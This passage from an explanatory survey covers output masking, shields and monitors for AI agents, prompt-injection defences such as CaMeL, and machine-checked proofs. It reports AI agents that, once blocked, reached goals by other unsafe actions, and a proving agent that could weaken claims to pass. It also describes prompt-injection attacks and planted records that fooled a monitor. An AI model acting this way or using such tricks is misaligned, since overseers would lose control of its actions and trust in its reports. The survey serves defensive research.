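The theorem holds here, since accuracy rises from 9% to 10%, but the mask also turns almost all the invalid outputs into valid wrong ones. Without a mask, the receiving program could reject invalid outputs and ask again until it got a valid one, which would be correct 91% of the time. The theorem compares masking only with a single unmasked attempt, so masking can still be much worse than retrying.

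Dropping the third assumption reverses the result. Suppose that the invalid outputs after A contain the correct answer in a slightly different form, such as JSON inside code-block markers. Software that strips the markers could use these outputs, which make up 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1%, of the total. Accuracy without the mask would then be 98%, and the mask would cut it to 10%. Nguyen and colleagues discuss this case in an appendix and argue that a designer who would accept the markers must write a schema that allows them.

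The first assumption fails when the mask also affects the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues observed models that, when asked for only JSON, reasoned in prose first and put the JSON at the end. A mask that requires the first token to be an opening brace prevents this, which may explain part of Verma's 25-point loss. The theorem does not cover such cases, and the researchers say the effect of constraining the reasoning is unpredictable. When they forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", most did better, but one lost 6.6 points on competition mathematics.

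One of Ray's experiments seems to contradict the theorem. A 1.5-billion-weight model had to turn 200 requests for meetings into calendar entries. The share of correct entries fell from 91.5% with only a prompt to 48.0% with a mask, although all the entries fitted the schema both times. In one case the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model booked 180 minutes.

The mask probably caused this drop by also excluding harmless variations, such as different spacing or field order, which pushed the model away from its usual way of writing the entry. If the model already produces valid entries every time, an exact mask would remove almost nothing, and accuracy should have stayed near 91.5%. Ray found that another model's accuracy changed when different software applied the same schema, which fits this explanation. The software that builds the mask therefore belongs to the trusted base, and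 an error in it can damage the content while every output still passes the schema check.

Nguyen and colleagues also report that constraints raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points. That gain was for Llama3-8B on a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names. A mask that enforced only the JSON format left accuracy at 53.6%. Accuracy rose to 71.0% when the mask also required exactly four letters, which corrected answers such as "oya" to "oyaa". The gain therefore depended on the designers knowing the answer's length in advance. Format masks helped most where models had failed to produce readable JSON. On the same puzzle with the reasoning inside the JSON, a format mask raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 23.1% to 86.7%.

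### Reasoning first and formatting later

If a required format disrupts reasoning, one remedy is to let the model finish reasoning before the format applies. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then rewrite the answer in the required format in a second call. This improved accuracy significantly over formatting in a single call in 42 of 72 combinations and reduced it in 2. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before giving the formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 combinations but reduced it in 11. The two-call method roughly doubles the number of tokens.

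Nguyen and colleagues avoid the second call by leaving the model unconstrained until it produces a chosen trigger, such as the token that normally ends a text, and then applying the mask only to the final answer. This added fewer than 15 tokens, and Llama3-8B solved 77.8% of school mathematics problems, compared with 71.8% when the mask covered the whole output. It is simpler to put a free-text field for reasoning at the start of the schema. *Prove What You Can* (2026) used such a schema for logic problems with five commercial models and found no apparent loss of accuracy. Its software used no mask and repaired malformed responses afterwards, and 34 of the 4,085 responses needed repair.

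With these remedies, only the final answer has a guaranteed form, and nothing ensures that it follows from the reasoning before it. This is acceptable for the payment software, which reads only the final message. To guarantee the form of everything customers see, the shop would have to hide the unconstrained text from them.

The distortion itself needs a different remedy, because a model that has reasoned well can still begin its answer with a token that leads to an unlikely output. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trains the model so that its probabilities fit the grammar better. For each input, the model samples three outputs under the mask and produces a fourth by beam search, which extends several promising partial outputs at once and keeps the best.

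A frozen copy of the original model then scores each output in two ways. The direct score is the average log-probability of the output's tokens given the input, calculated without the mask. In the A-and-B example, this favours the valid string after B, whose unmasked probability is 0.09, over the one after A, at 0.009. But the direct score alone tends to reward bland outputs that leave out information. The reverse score therefore measures how well the frozen model can reconstruct the input from the output. After scaling the two scores to comparable sizes, the training program combines them as

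reward = (1 − λ) · direct + λ · reverse,

where λ is usually 0.5. It makes an output more likely if its reward exceeds the average of the other three and less likely if it falls short, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Nobody has to supply correct answers.

Tuccio and colleagues tested Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights on three tasks: translating English into written sign-language notation, classifying scientific abstracts and finding names in text. Training improved results by an average of 9.8 points over greedy decoding under the same mask. The largest gain was 22.8 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Training with only one of the two scores sometimes made a model worse than before.

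The trained models need no search in use, but the training has to be repeated for every new grammar. Training also does not always give better results than using more computation on each answer. On a name-finding task, the untrained 8-billion-weight model scored 85.7 with beam search, while the trained version scored 78.7 with greedy decoding. Training may be worthwhile for a company that uses one fixed schema millions of times, but an agent that has to use new tools every day would do better with a search method or a second call.

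### Valid messages with wrong contents

Even a carefully designed mask cannot ensure that a valid message is correct. In *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026) trained small models to convert pizza orders into structured data. When generating JSON without a mask, one model produced unreadable output for only 0.3% of orders. But it turned 14.9% into well-formed orders for the wrong food, which a mask cannot prevent.

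The choice of format mattered more. When the target was a short sequence of ordinary words, such as "pizza 1 extra cheese pepperoni", the share of well-formed but wrong orders fell to 4.5%, and 4.6% were unreadable. Overall accuracy rose from 81.6% to 87.5%. The restaurant's software can detect an unreadable order and ask the customer again. A mask would remove this warning and turn some unreadable orders into well-formed but wrong ones.

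Chavan's tests included a task in which the model had to search the web and then send an email. One model stopped after the search call, with or without a mask, because the schema required only one call. Another made both calls under the mask, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Both outputs fit the schema. Masks did correct some content. For example, forcing prices to be numbers instead of text raised two models' scores on reading a receipt from 0% to 100%. Verma found no such benefit for two models that already wrote valid calls to other software. Adding the mask left their accuracy at about 55%.

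A stricter schema would prevent some of these errors. It could require two calls, or limit meetings to an hour, which would have blocked the 180-minute booking but not a 45-minute one. If the output is a formal proof, a verifier can reject wrong contents as well as a wrong form. In the refund agent's payment message, a grammar can only ensure things like the amount being a whole number of cents. Whether the customer paid for the order and confirmed her identity depends on the shop's records, so software has to check the payment against them before it goes through.

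## Checking an agent's actions before they run

The checking program sits between the agent and its tools and decides on each action before it takes effect. Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program has to try bad actions to discover that they are bad, which is unacceptable if one of them could wreck a vehicle. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed a shield that keeps the learner within a temporal-logic specification during and after training.

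### How to compute a shield

Suppose a driverless truck can be in four states: depot, road, ramp and ditch. The specification is that it must never be in the ditch. Engineers list the actions available in each state and every state each action might lead to.

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | Wait | Depot |
| Depot | Leave | Road |
| Road | Return | Depot |
| Road | Climb | Ramp |
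| Ramp | Brake | Ramp or ditch |
| Ramp | Accelerate | Road or ditch |

The computation starts with the states that do not themselves break the rule, so W₀ = {depot, road, ramp}. It then repeatedly removes any state from which every action might leave the set:

Wₖ₊₁ = {s in Wₖ : some action in s leads only to states in Wₖ}.

On the ramp, both braking and accelerating may end in the ditch, so the first round removes the ramp. The road stays because the truck can return to the depot, and the depot stays because the truck can wait there. The second round removes nothing, so the computation stops with W = {depot, road}.

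The shield permits an action only if all its possible outcomes are in W. It therefore forbids climbing the ramp, although being on the ramp breaks no rule. A check of only the next state would let the truck climb, and no safe action would then remain. Removals can also spread backwards. If the truck could not turn around on the road, the second round would remove the road too, and the shield would keep the truck in the depot.

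Alshiekh and colleagues describe this as a game in which the environment chooses the outcome of each action, and W is the winning region. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) explains that a state is safe if the controller has a strategy for staying in safe states whatever the environment does.

Alshiekh and colleagues give an example of a water tank whose level must stay below 100 litres. Once the inlet valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds, and it lets in up to 2 litres per second. Opening it at 94 litres could therefore raise the level to 100, so the shield blocks opening it above 93. The game for this tank has 602 states, and a computer solves it before the learner starts.

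A shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions, or it can replace the learner's choice if it is unsafe. The second method also works with a controller that nobody can retrain. Penalizing unsafe choices during training may teach the learner to avoid them, but it does not guarantee that the learner will never make one, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only when the environment, as modelled, could then force a violation. The shield is still very cautious, because it treats a one-in-a-million skid like a certain one. If the truck's only customer lived beyond the ramp, the shield would prevent every delivery. Some newer shields use probabilities instead. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that automatically models a small grid world and calculates the lowest achievable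 probability of ever falling into lava. The user can then choose how strict to make the shield.

The model of the environment is part of the trusted base. If the truck can also skid off the road into the ditch and the engineers left this out of the model, the shield will permit a drive that ends in the ditch.

### Monitors for language-model agents

Safety checks for language-model agents usually don't use the game, because nobody can list every state that a customer conversation or a web page might produce. Instead, a monitor checks each proposed tool call and the conversation history against the rules, then allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person. According to Dantas and colleagues, a monitor called AgentSpec takes milliseconds per rule and prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write code.

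A monitor needs only one bit of memory to enforce the refund rule ¬r W c, which forbids any refund before the shop's system has confirmed the customer's identity. The bit starts at "unconfirmed". The monitor allows the agent to look up an order, but if the agent proposes a refund, the monitor blocks the call and returns the reason. The agent then asks the customer for proof of identity. Once the shop's system confirms it, the bit changes to "confirmed", and the monitor allows the refund if the agent proposes it again. For a customer who cannot use the normal procedure, the shop could have the monitor refer the refund to a manager instead of blocking it.

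The monitor doesn't need to look ahead because the agent can always decline to pay, so the conversation never reaches a state like the ramp. The bit must come from the shop's system, because if the agent could set it by reporting that the customer seemed genuine, the monitor would only be checking the agent's opinion.

This kind of monitor cannot enforce the companion rule that every valid request eventually leads to a payment. At any point in the conversation, the payment might still come, so there is no single call to block. Software can enforce such a rule only if it sees the agent's whole plan in advance.

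### Separating the plan from untrusted data

In 2025 Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a design in which the agent writes its whole plan in advance. It is meant to stop prompt injection, an attack that gets an agent to obey instructions hidden in an email or web page it was only supposed to read. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The privileged model sees the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and can only return values such as a name or a date. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.

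Suppose a user asks the agent to tell Bob about a meeting. The program reads the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. An attacker who has posted in the channel cannot add a step, because the program existed before either model read the post. However, the attacker may be able to change the address that the quarantined model returns.

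CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that inspects the labels and allows or denies the call. A policy that forbids sending messages to an address taken from untrusted text would stop the attack, but it would also block legitimate messages to Bob, because his real address comes from the same source.

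Since the program is fixed, other software can inspect it before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues turn it into a finite set of states and test it against temporal-logic rules using a model checker, which explores every path through those states. This can enforce rules about what must eventually happen, such as requiring the agent to resolve or escalate every security ticket it opens. In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans, their system caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They chose rules that CaMeL's policies cannot easily express, so the test shows what model checking can add, but not how often it would matter.

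### What the separation costs

Comparisons of runs with and without the policies give the clearest evidence of how much the policies reduce task completion. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a collection of 97 everyday tasks used to test agents against prompt injection. With its policies on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs with each of two models, about half as many as without the policies, because the strict rules made many tasks impossible. Policies similarly reduced the number of tasks completed by TypeGuard, a similar system, from 15 to 8 of 21 in a workplace chat application.

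Even without policies, the separation lowers task success, because the privileged model has to write a program for data it has not seen. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave CaMeL to every agent in teams that divide up industrial maintenance tasks, and switched the policies off. Task success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On a version of AgentDojo for teams, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining successful attacks came through messages between agents, and a stricter message format stopped them.

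Two tests ran CaMeL on all 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks. In Nikolaou and colleagues' test, CaMeL completed 49 tasks using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Its policies blocked at least 17 legitimate tasks, and another 22 failed because the program did not do what the user wanted, which a stronger model might have avoided. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 tasks, while two competing defences completed 59 each. However, none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. The two tests had different set-ups and neither included an unprotected agent, so these totals do not directly measure how much CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent completes.

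An operator could keep the separation and drop the policies. Garby and colleagues paired 16 banking tasks with nine attacks each and found that in 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack required a tool that would never appear in the program for the user's task. The separation alone generally defeats those attacks. It would protect the refund agent less, because that agent's programs often include a payment and an attacker would only have to change the amount or the account.

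Another option is to let the program declare that it trusts a particular value, such as the amount on a bill that the user has asked it to pay. Garby and colleagues built an agent that can do this. It completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its policies on, and 2 of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded. Labels can't show whether a bill is honest, and in both successful attacks the user had told the agent to pay whatever a file requested and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

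### The verifier tax

An agent that does nothing breaks no rules, and one that ignores the rules may finish every task. The safe success rate counts only tasks that an agent completes correctly with no violation of the specification. For n tasks it is

SSR = (1/n) · Σ sᵢ(1 − vᵢ),

where sᵢ is 1 if the agent completed task i and 0 otherwise, and vᵢ is 1 if it broke a rule at least once along the way and 0 otherwise.

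*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, March 2026) used this measure to test whether blocking unsafe actions produces safe results. The agents handled 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service with written company policies. Another language model played the customer. An agent succeeded if the company's database ended in the correct state, and a separate script checked for violations, such as changing a booking before verifying the customer's identity.

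The study compared three architectures. In the simplest, a language model calls the tools directly. The second, Triad, adds a planner that chooses the next step and a verifier that can reject a proposed action. The third, Triad-Safety, also gives the verifier the company's policy rules. The same model plays all the roles, so the verifier is a prompted language model rather than a program that consults the database. After three rejections in a row, the last proposal goes through anyway, but this happened in fewer than 1.5% of the runs with a verifier. There were 2,970 runs in total, using two fairly small open models.

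In one airline task, the agent proposed changing a customer's flights without checking who she was. The verifier rejected the call and gave the reason. The agent then asked for a passport number or an email address and postcode, and completed the task safely. The refund monitor should work this way, but such recoveries were unusual. The verifier caught up to 94% of unsafe proposals, yet the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings. Blocked agents often reached the goal in other unsafe ways.

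The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, followed by the safe success rate.

| Model and tasks | No verifier | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 / 0.0 | 25.3 / 0.7 | 23.3 / 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 / 0.0 | 20.0 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 / 0.7 | 26.0 / 5.3 | 25.3 / 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 / 2.6 | 5.5 / 4.4 | 5.5 / 2.9 |

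The architectures with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the simple one. Sah and colleagues call this increase the verifier tax, but part of it comes from the planner. They did not test a planner without a verifier, so the verifier's share is unknown.

Without a verifier, the agents' safe success rate was between 0% and 2.6%. When the researchers added one, that rate stayed the same or rose in all eight comparisons, and total success changed by less than 4 points in either direction. In this experiment, the verifiers did little to make weak agents work safely, and the architectures containing them were expensive to run.

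Dantas and colleagues use the term "verifier tax" for the gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely, and list "enforcement reduces SSR" among the field's main claims. They rate the certainty of the evidence for this claim "Very Low", their lowest rating, which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. The evidence comes from one study of one kind of task, with no confidence intervals for the main figures, and they found no independent replication. They give the same rating to the claim that enforcement can achieve perfect compliance, so their survey does not favour either claim.

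### Checks that raised task success

In *Reason Less, Verify More* (July 2026), Reddy, Challaram and Basu found that simple checks can help an agent complete more tasks. They used the airline tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Some of the tools in these tasks carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. If an agent cancels a ticket that the customer has no right to cancel, the tool reports no error. In 78% of the failures they observed, the database ended in the wrong state and no tool had reported an error.

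The researchers wrote four checks as ordinary code. Before the agent changes a record, the code reads the database and tests a rule, for example whether the fare, the timing and the insurance permit a cancellation. With these checks, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same when the researchers repeated the test with new random seeds. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test.

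The gain came mostly from the tasks in which a check blocked something. On those 26 tasks success rose by 19.2 points, while on the other 24 it rose by 5.0 points, which could be chance. Weighted by their share of the 50 tasks, the two changes add up to the overall gain:

0.52 × 19.2 + 0.48 × 5.0 ≈ 12.4.

Almost all of the improvement came from the cancellation check, which blocked 161 calls, all correctly. Another of the four checks was right only 5% of the time, so a company would need to test each one separately.

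Total success rose by 12.4 points in Reddy and colleagues' experiment but barely moved in Sah and colleagues', so the safe success rate does not explain why their results differ. The quality of the checks is a more likely explanation. Reddy and colleagues' code looked up the facts in the database, whereas the verifier in *The Verifier Tax* was a small language model judging from text. Sah and colleagues recommend replacing such verifiers with code that traces each value in a call to its source. The tools also matter, since Reddy and colleagues' approach added little in the retail part of τ²-bench, where the tools already refuse forbidden requests. Reddy and colleagues did not report a safe success rate, so some of their successful runs may have broken rules that the four checks did not cover.

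*CT0* (2026) provides more direct evidence that the quality of a check affects how many tasks the agent can still complete, because it compares different guards on the same 32 AgentDojo tasks. Without a guard, the agent completed 23 tasks when nobody attacked it, and 16 of 64 attacks succeeded. A guard labelled S1 reduced the completed tasks to 13 and the successful attacks to 4. Another guard, S2, reduced the completed tasks only to 22 and the successful attacks to 2.

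Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which applies temporal rules while the model is writing a tool call, much as a grammar mask enforces syntax. The model then produces a permitted call instead of having to recover from a rejected one. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

### Rules that depend on missing history

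*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (October 2026) shows how a well-written rule can fail when the monitor lacks the right records. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues tested five general rules offline on recorded runs from AgentDojo and on 483 attacks from STAC, in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful one. Each rule required approval before a risky type of action, such as deleting data or sending money. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8% of the STAC attacks, but also 29.3% of the AgentDojo runs that contained no attack.

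On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the five rules flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the ordinary runs. The false alarm rate is high because the user in AgentDojo gives only one instruction, at the start, so the records contain no later approvals. A rule against paying without approval therefore flags every payment. These figures do not measure task success, because no agent ran with the monitor in place. An agent might have recovered from a block by asking for approval.

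The refund rule would fail in the same way if the shop's software did not record identity checks. Such records are possible in other settings. Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 runs from τ-bench, where the customer keeps talking to the agent, and found explicit permission before a database change in 52.5% of the runs.

Even in AgentDojo, the monitor could draw on more of the history. The researchers replaced the general payment rule with one that flags a payment only if the recipient does not appear in the account's earlier records. False alarms on banking tasks fell from 44% to 24%, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. Across 700 ordinary banking runs by many models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

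However, an attacker may be able to tamper with the history. When the researchers planted misleading text in the records, the monitor accepted the attacker's account as a known recipient in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. They stopped this by making the monitor accept only recipients returned by a lookup that the agent itself had made. This changed neither detection nor false alarms. The lookup tool is now part of the trusted base, so an attacker who controlled it could still get a false recipient accepted.

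## Programs and answers delivered with machine-checked proofs

A monitor has to judge every action while the agent is working, but if the agent's job is to write a program, a proof can establish before the program runs whether it could ever break a given rule. An AI system can also attach a proof to its answer to a mathematical question. A separate checker accepts or rejects either kind of proof before anyone relies on the result, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote it.

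### Checking is easier than finding

Suppose an AI system reports that 8,051 is not a prime number. Confirming this from scratch takes more than twenty trial divisions. If the system also gives the factors 83 and 97, one multiplication confirms it. This check works however the system found the factors, and even if the system is dishonest, because a wrong pair, such as 83 and 99, gives the wrong product.

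Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq extend this to long arguments. The user states a theorem in a formal language and supplies a proof, which the software expands into steps that each apply one rule of logic to earlier results. The proof assistant's kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. Because the kernel checks every proof, the tools that search for proofs can be large and complicated without adding to the code that must be trusted. Lean's developers describe one such tool, grind, which combines several algebraic methods but must express its results as ordinary proofs for the kernel to check.

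In the 1990s, the computer scientist George Necula applied the idea to software as proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run. *Keel* (2026) uses the method inside Linux, which lets users load small programs into the core of the operating system if a built-in analysis finds them safe. When the analysis fails to show that a safe program is safe, the program's author can attach a proof. The checker has a work limit and rejects any proof that would exceed it, because a hostile author might submit a proof designed to keep the checker running forever. ExoBPF, an earlier project with a similar aim, ended after its proofs turned out to be very large.

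A kernel checks that a proof establishes its theorem, but not that the theorem is the one somebody asked for. An AI system trying to finish a proof could weaken the claim or add an assumption that makes it easier to prove. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, a system that wrote proofs for two cryptographic libraries in real use. People set the preconditions and postconditions of the libraries' functions, and the AI agent could write only the proofs. Programs called gates rejected any change that weakened a claim, enlarged the trusted base or broke another part of the library. The project still recorded some false successes, which its developers attribute to gaps in these controls rather than to the agent's proving ability. They also concede that the gates block only the kinds of cheating that somebody has thought of.

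### What one theorem covers

The file-compression program that AI agents wrote and verified in Lean has a specification of one line. In slightly simplified notation, it is

for every file d, setting s and limit m with size(d) ≤ m, decompress(compress(d, s), m) = d.

Here s is the compression setting and m is the size of the largest file the decompressor will produce. The theorem covers files with any content and all 256 settings, including combinations that no tester would try.

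However, two functions that return every file unchanged would also satisfy the formula, because it does not require the compressed file to be smaller. It also does not require the standard zlib format, so the project ran the original library's test suite as well. The theorem applies only to files that the program compressed, so it does not cover damaged downloads or files built by an attacker. It also sets no limit on running time or memory.

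Some theorems leave much less room for doubt about their meaning. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, produced the first complete computer-checked proof. The proof fills 13 million lines of Lean and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. To see what Claude proved, a mathematician can read the short final statement, the definitions behind it and the list of axioms. The axioms matter because the fake proof by Trail of Bits had the same conclusion. Few programs have specifications as short and familiar as the statement of this theorem.

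### The human cost of a proof

Until recently, such proofs took too much work for almost all software projects. The seL4 team reported in 2009 that its proof had taken about 20 person-years. About 9 went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse, and 11 went into the proof of the kernel itself, which then had 8,700 lines of C, or about 800 lines per specialist per year.

AI first sped up this kind of work and then did most of it. Lean's developers describe how the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified part of Move, a language for financial contracts, with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The project's 39,000 lines took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. The models handled routine cases and repairs, but Sergey had to devise the new proof strategies. By autumn 2026, two companies had reported proofs on a far larger scale.

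### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

OSS-Fuzz is a Google project that tests open-source libraries by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and watching for crashes. To use it, developers write entry points, short programs that pass an input to some part of their library. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a start-up, that turned these tests into theorems. For an entry point e, the theorem has roughly this form:

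for every input x smaller than 64 MB, e(x) exits normally.

A normal exit means no crash, no failed assertion (a check the developers wrote into the code) and no memory-safety error, such as reading past the end of a list. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries within a few weeks, and that Rocq's kernel checked them.

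Proof has the greatest advantage over fuzzing for bugs with rare triggers. If a bug causes a crash only when four particular bytes of the input have particular values, a random input has a 1 in 2³² chance of triggering it, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. At a thousand tests per second, the first crash would take about 50 days on average. With eight bytes, it would take more than 500 million years. Real fuzzers do much better because they detect when an input reaches new code and build on that input, but they can still miss a bug for years. A no-crash theorem is false if even one input triggers the bug, so nobody can prove it until the bug is fixed. Anthropic reports that Claude found bugs that had escaped detection for years and patched bugs that came up during the work.

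The theorems describe a simplified computer. Each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a RISC-V processor, under a model of how Linux behaves. The proofs are about the compiled file, which contains all the code the program needs, and not the source code, so the compiler does not have to be correct. But most servers and desktop computers have x86 processors, and the same library compiled for x86 is a different file that these proofs do not cover. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) explains that x86 is notably harder to model and presents what his team believes is the first published proof of this kind for a complete x86 program running under Linux.

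Requiring a normal exit also does not ensure correct output. An image library that decoded every photograph as a black square would meet the requirement unless one of the developers' assertions ruled that out. The theorem covers only the code that an entry point can reach. Where Claude had to repair a library first, the guarantee applies only to the repaired version. The figure of 239 is not a success rate, because Anthropic is also publishing specifications for entry points that Claude could not prove safe.

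### Signal's encryption down to machine code

Google DeepMind verified fewer programs but proved much more about each. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that verified central parts of libsignal, the library behind the messaging app Signal. One agent drafts specifications in Lean under human guidance. A formal model of the AArch64 processor family, which most phones use, defines what each machine instruction does. Other agents search for proofs on their own, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel has checked it against the specification that people approved.

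The proofs cover two parts of Signal's protocol. In the first, a handshake, two phones agree on a secret key by a method designed to withstand quantum computers. In the second, the Triple Ratchet, they keep replacing their keys as the conversation goes on. Chaudhuri and colleagues established four properties:

- handshake secrecy, which keeps the first key from anyone listening in
- authentication, which assures each phone that it is talking to the right partner
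- forward secrecy, which protects old messages from a thief who steals today's keys
- post-compromise security, which makes a conversation private again after such a theft, once the phones have exchanged new keys.

Some of the proofs are symbolic. They treat the encryption as unbreakable and rule out attacks that replay or recombine messages. Others are computational and allow an attacker to guess, but they limit the chance of success, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard.

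Earlier proofs about protocols usually concerned the design, but a protocol with a sound design can still fail because of an error in its code. Chaudhuri and colleagues say their proofs are the first to connect protocol guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Schock (2026) reports in *AlphaProof Code* that the work took four weeks, and people had to review only about 1% of the code base.

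EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the verified file is a small test program built around libsignal that handles one-to-one sessions and messages, so the proofs do not cover the whole library. They also exclude the app's screens and the phone's operating system, so someone who picks up an unlocked phone can still read the messages.

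The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. The announcement by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, gives a lower figure of over three million lines. In the Anthropic study, the proofs come to about 180 million lines, but the programmer Alperen Keles puts the amount of Rocq that Claude wrote at a billion, which may include discarded attempts. These differences should have little effect on trust in the results, because the kernel checks every line of the final proof. The 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model matter more, since no kernel can check whether they are right.

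### Can people review 26,000 lines?

Machine-checked proofs change what reviewers read. Microsoft engineers are rewriting the company's cryptographic library, SymCrypt, in Rust and verifying it in Lean. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that people concentrate on the main properties and on the formal versions of published standards, while AI agents write the proofs and the intermediate properties. Reviewers can compare the formal text with the official standard clause by clause, which is an unusual advantage. The first release includes complete proofs for two algorithms in test versions of Windows.

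Reading 26,000 lines is feasible. At 100 lines an hour, one person would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, and several specialists could each do it independently. The total is far less than 6.5 million lines, but more than twice the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code in seL4. Part of the work is also reusable, because a good model of the processor can be used for every program that runs on it.

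Reviewers can read the lines and still miss a mistake. People in Siu and colleagues' capture-the-flag experiment often misjudged much shorter specifications, though experts working for weeks on security definitions they know well should do better.

Keles (2026) makes this objection in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. A bug report is easy to verify because anyone can run the failing example, but a proof makes a claim about all cases, and a single error in the definitions or the machine model may invalidate it. He writes that proving properties of compiled programs helps, because a processor is probably simpler to model than a programming language. The models of the processor and of Linux still need to be checked.

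Keles also thinks AI has weakened an informal safeguard. When a proof took years, researchers staked their reputations on it, reviewers examined it closely, and other teams built on the result, so readers could reasonably assume that the theorem was not trivial. Now that AI systems can produce verified software in bulk, he wants people to name the exact properties and assumptions instead of using the phrase "formally verified software". He credits both Anthropic and Google DeepMind with doing so. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, likewise argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models because proofs now take less effort. They describe how an Anthropic engineer asked a model to formalise some of the company's own code and obtained 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but it does not show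 whether the code is correct.

Besides reading, reviewers can run the processor model and a real chip on the same instructions and compare the results. They can also damage the code on purpose, as with the mutated conversations that test a refund rule. Google DeepMind took a separate copy of the library and restored two bugs that Signal had already fixed. Schock reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the damaged version was insecure. If the agents had instead proved the damaged code secure, the specification would have been too weak. Two bugs are a small sample, and both were of known kinds.

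Machine-checked proofs may still be worth the effort, because otherwise people must review AI-written code directly, and AI systems can write more of it than anyone can read. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes one formal methods specialist's work with a fleet of AI agents under constant machine checking. It concludes that, at the speed the agents work, proof checking saves more work than it causes. It acknowledges that AI has reduced the work of producing proofs but not, by itself, the work needed to trust them. It does not claim that other people would get the same results.

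### Replacing a trained network with verified code

In all these projects, the AI system writes proofs about something other than itself. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, instead want proofs about the AI systems that people deploy. They regard the inner workings of language models as too messy to verify, so they expect that powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks.

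Neural networks would still learn how to perform tasks, but an AI system would then write a conventional program for each task or extract one from the network. Extraction relies on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms that a network's weights carry out. Each program would come with a proof that it meets a specification, and people would keep control of the specification. Computer hardware would not run powerful programs that lacked such a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this is the only way to guarantee control over an AI more intelligent than people, because no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem.

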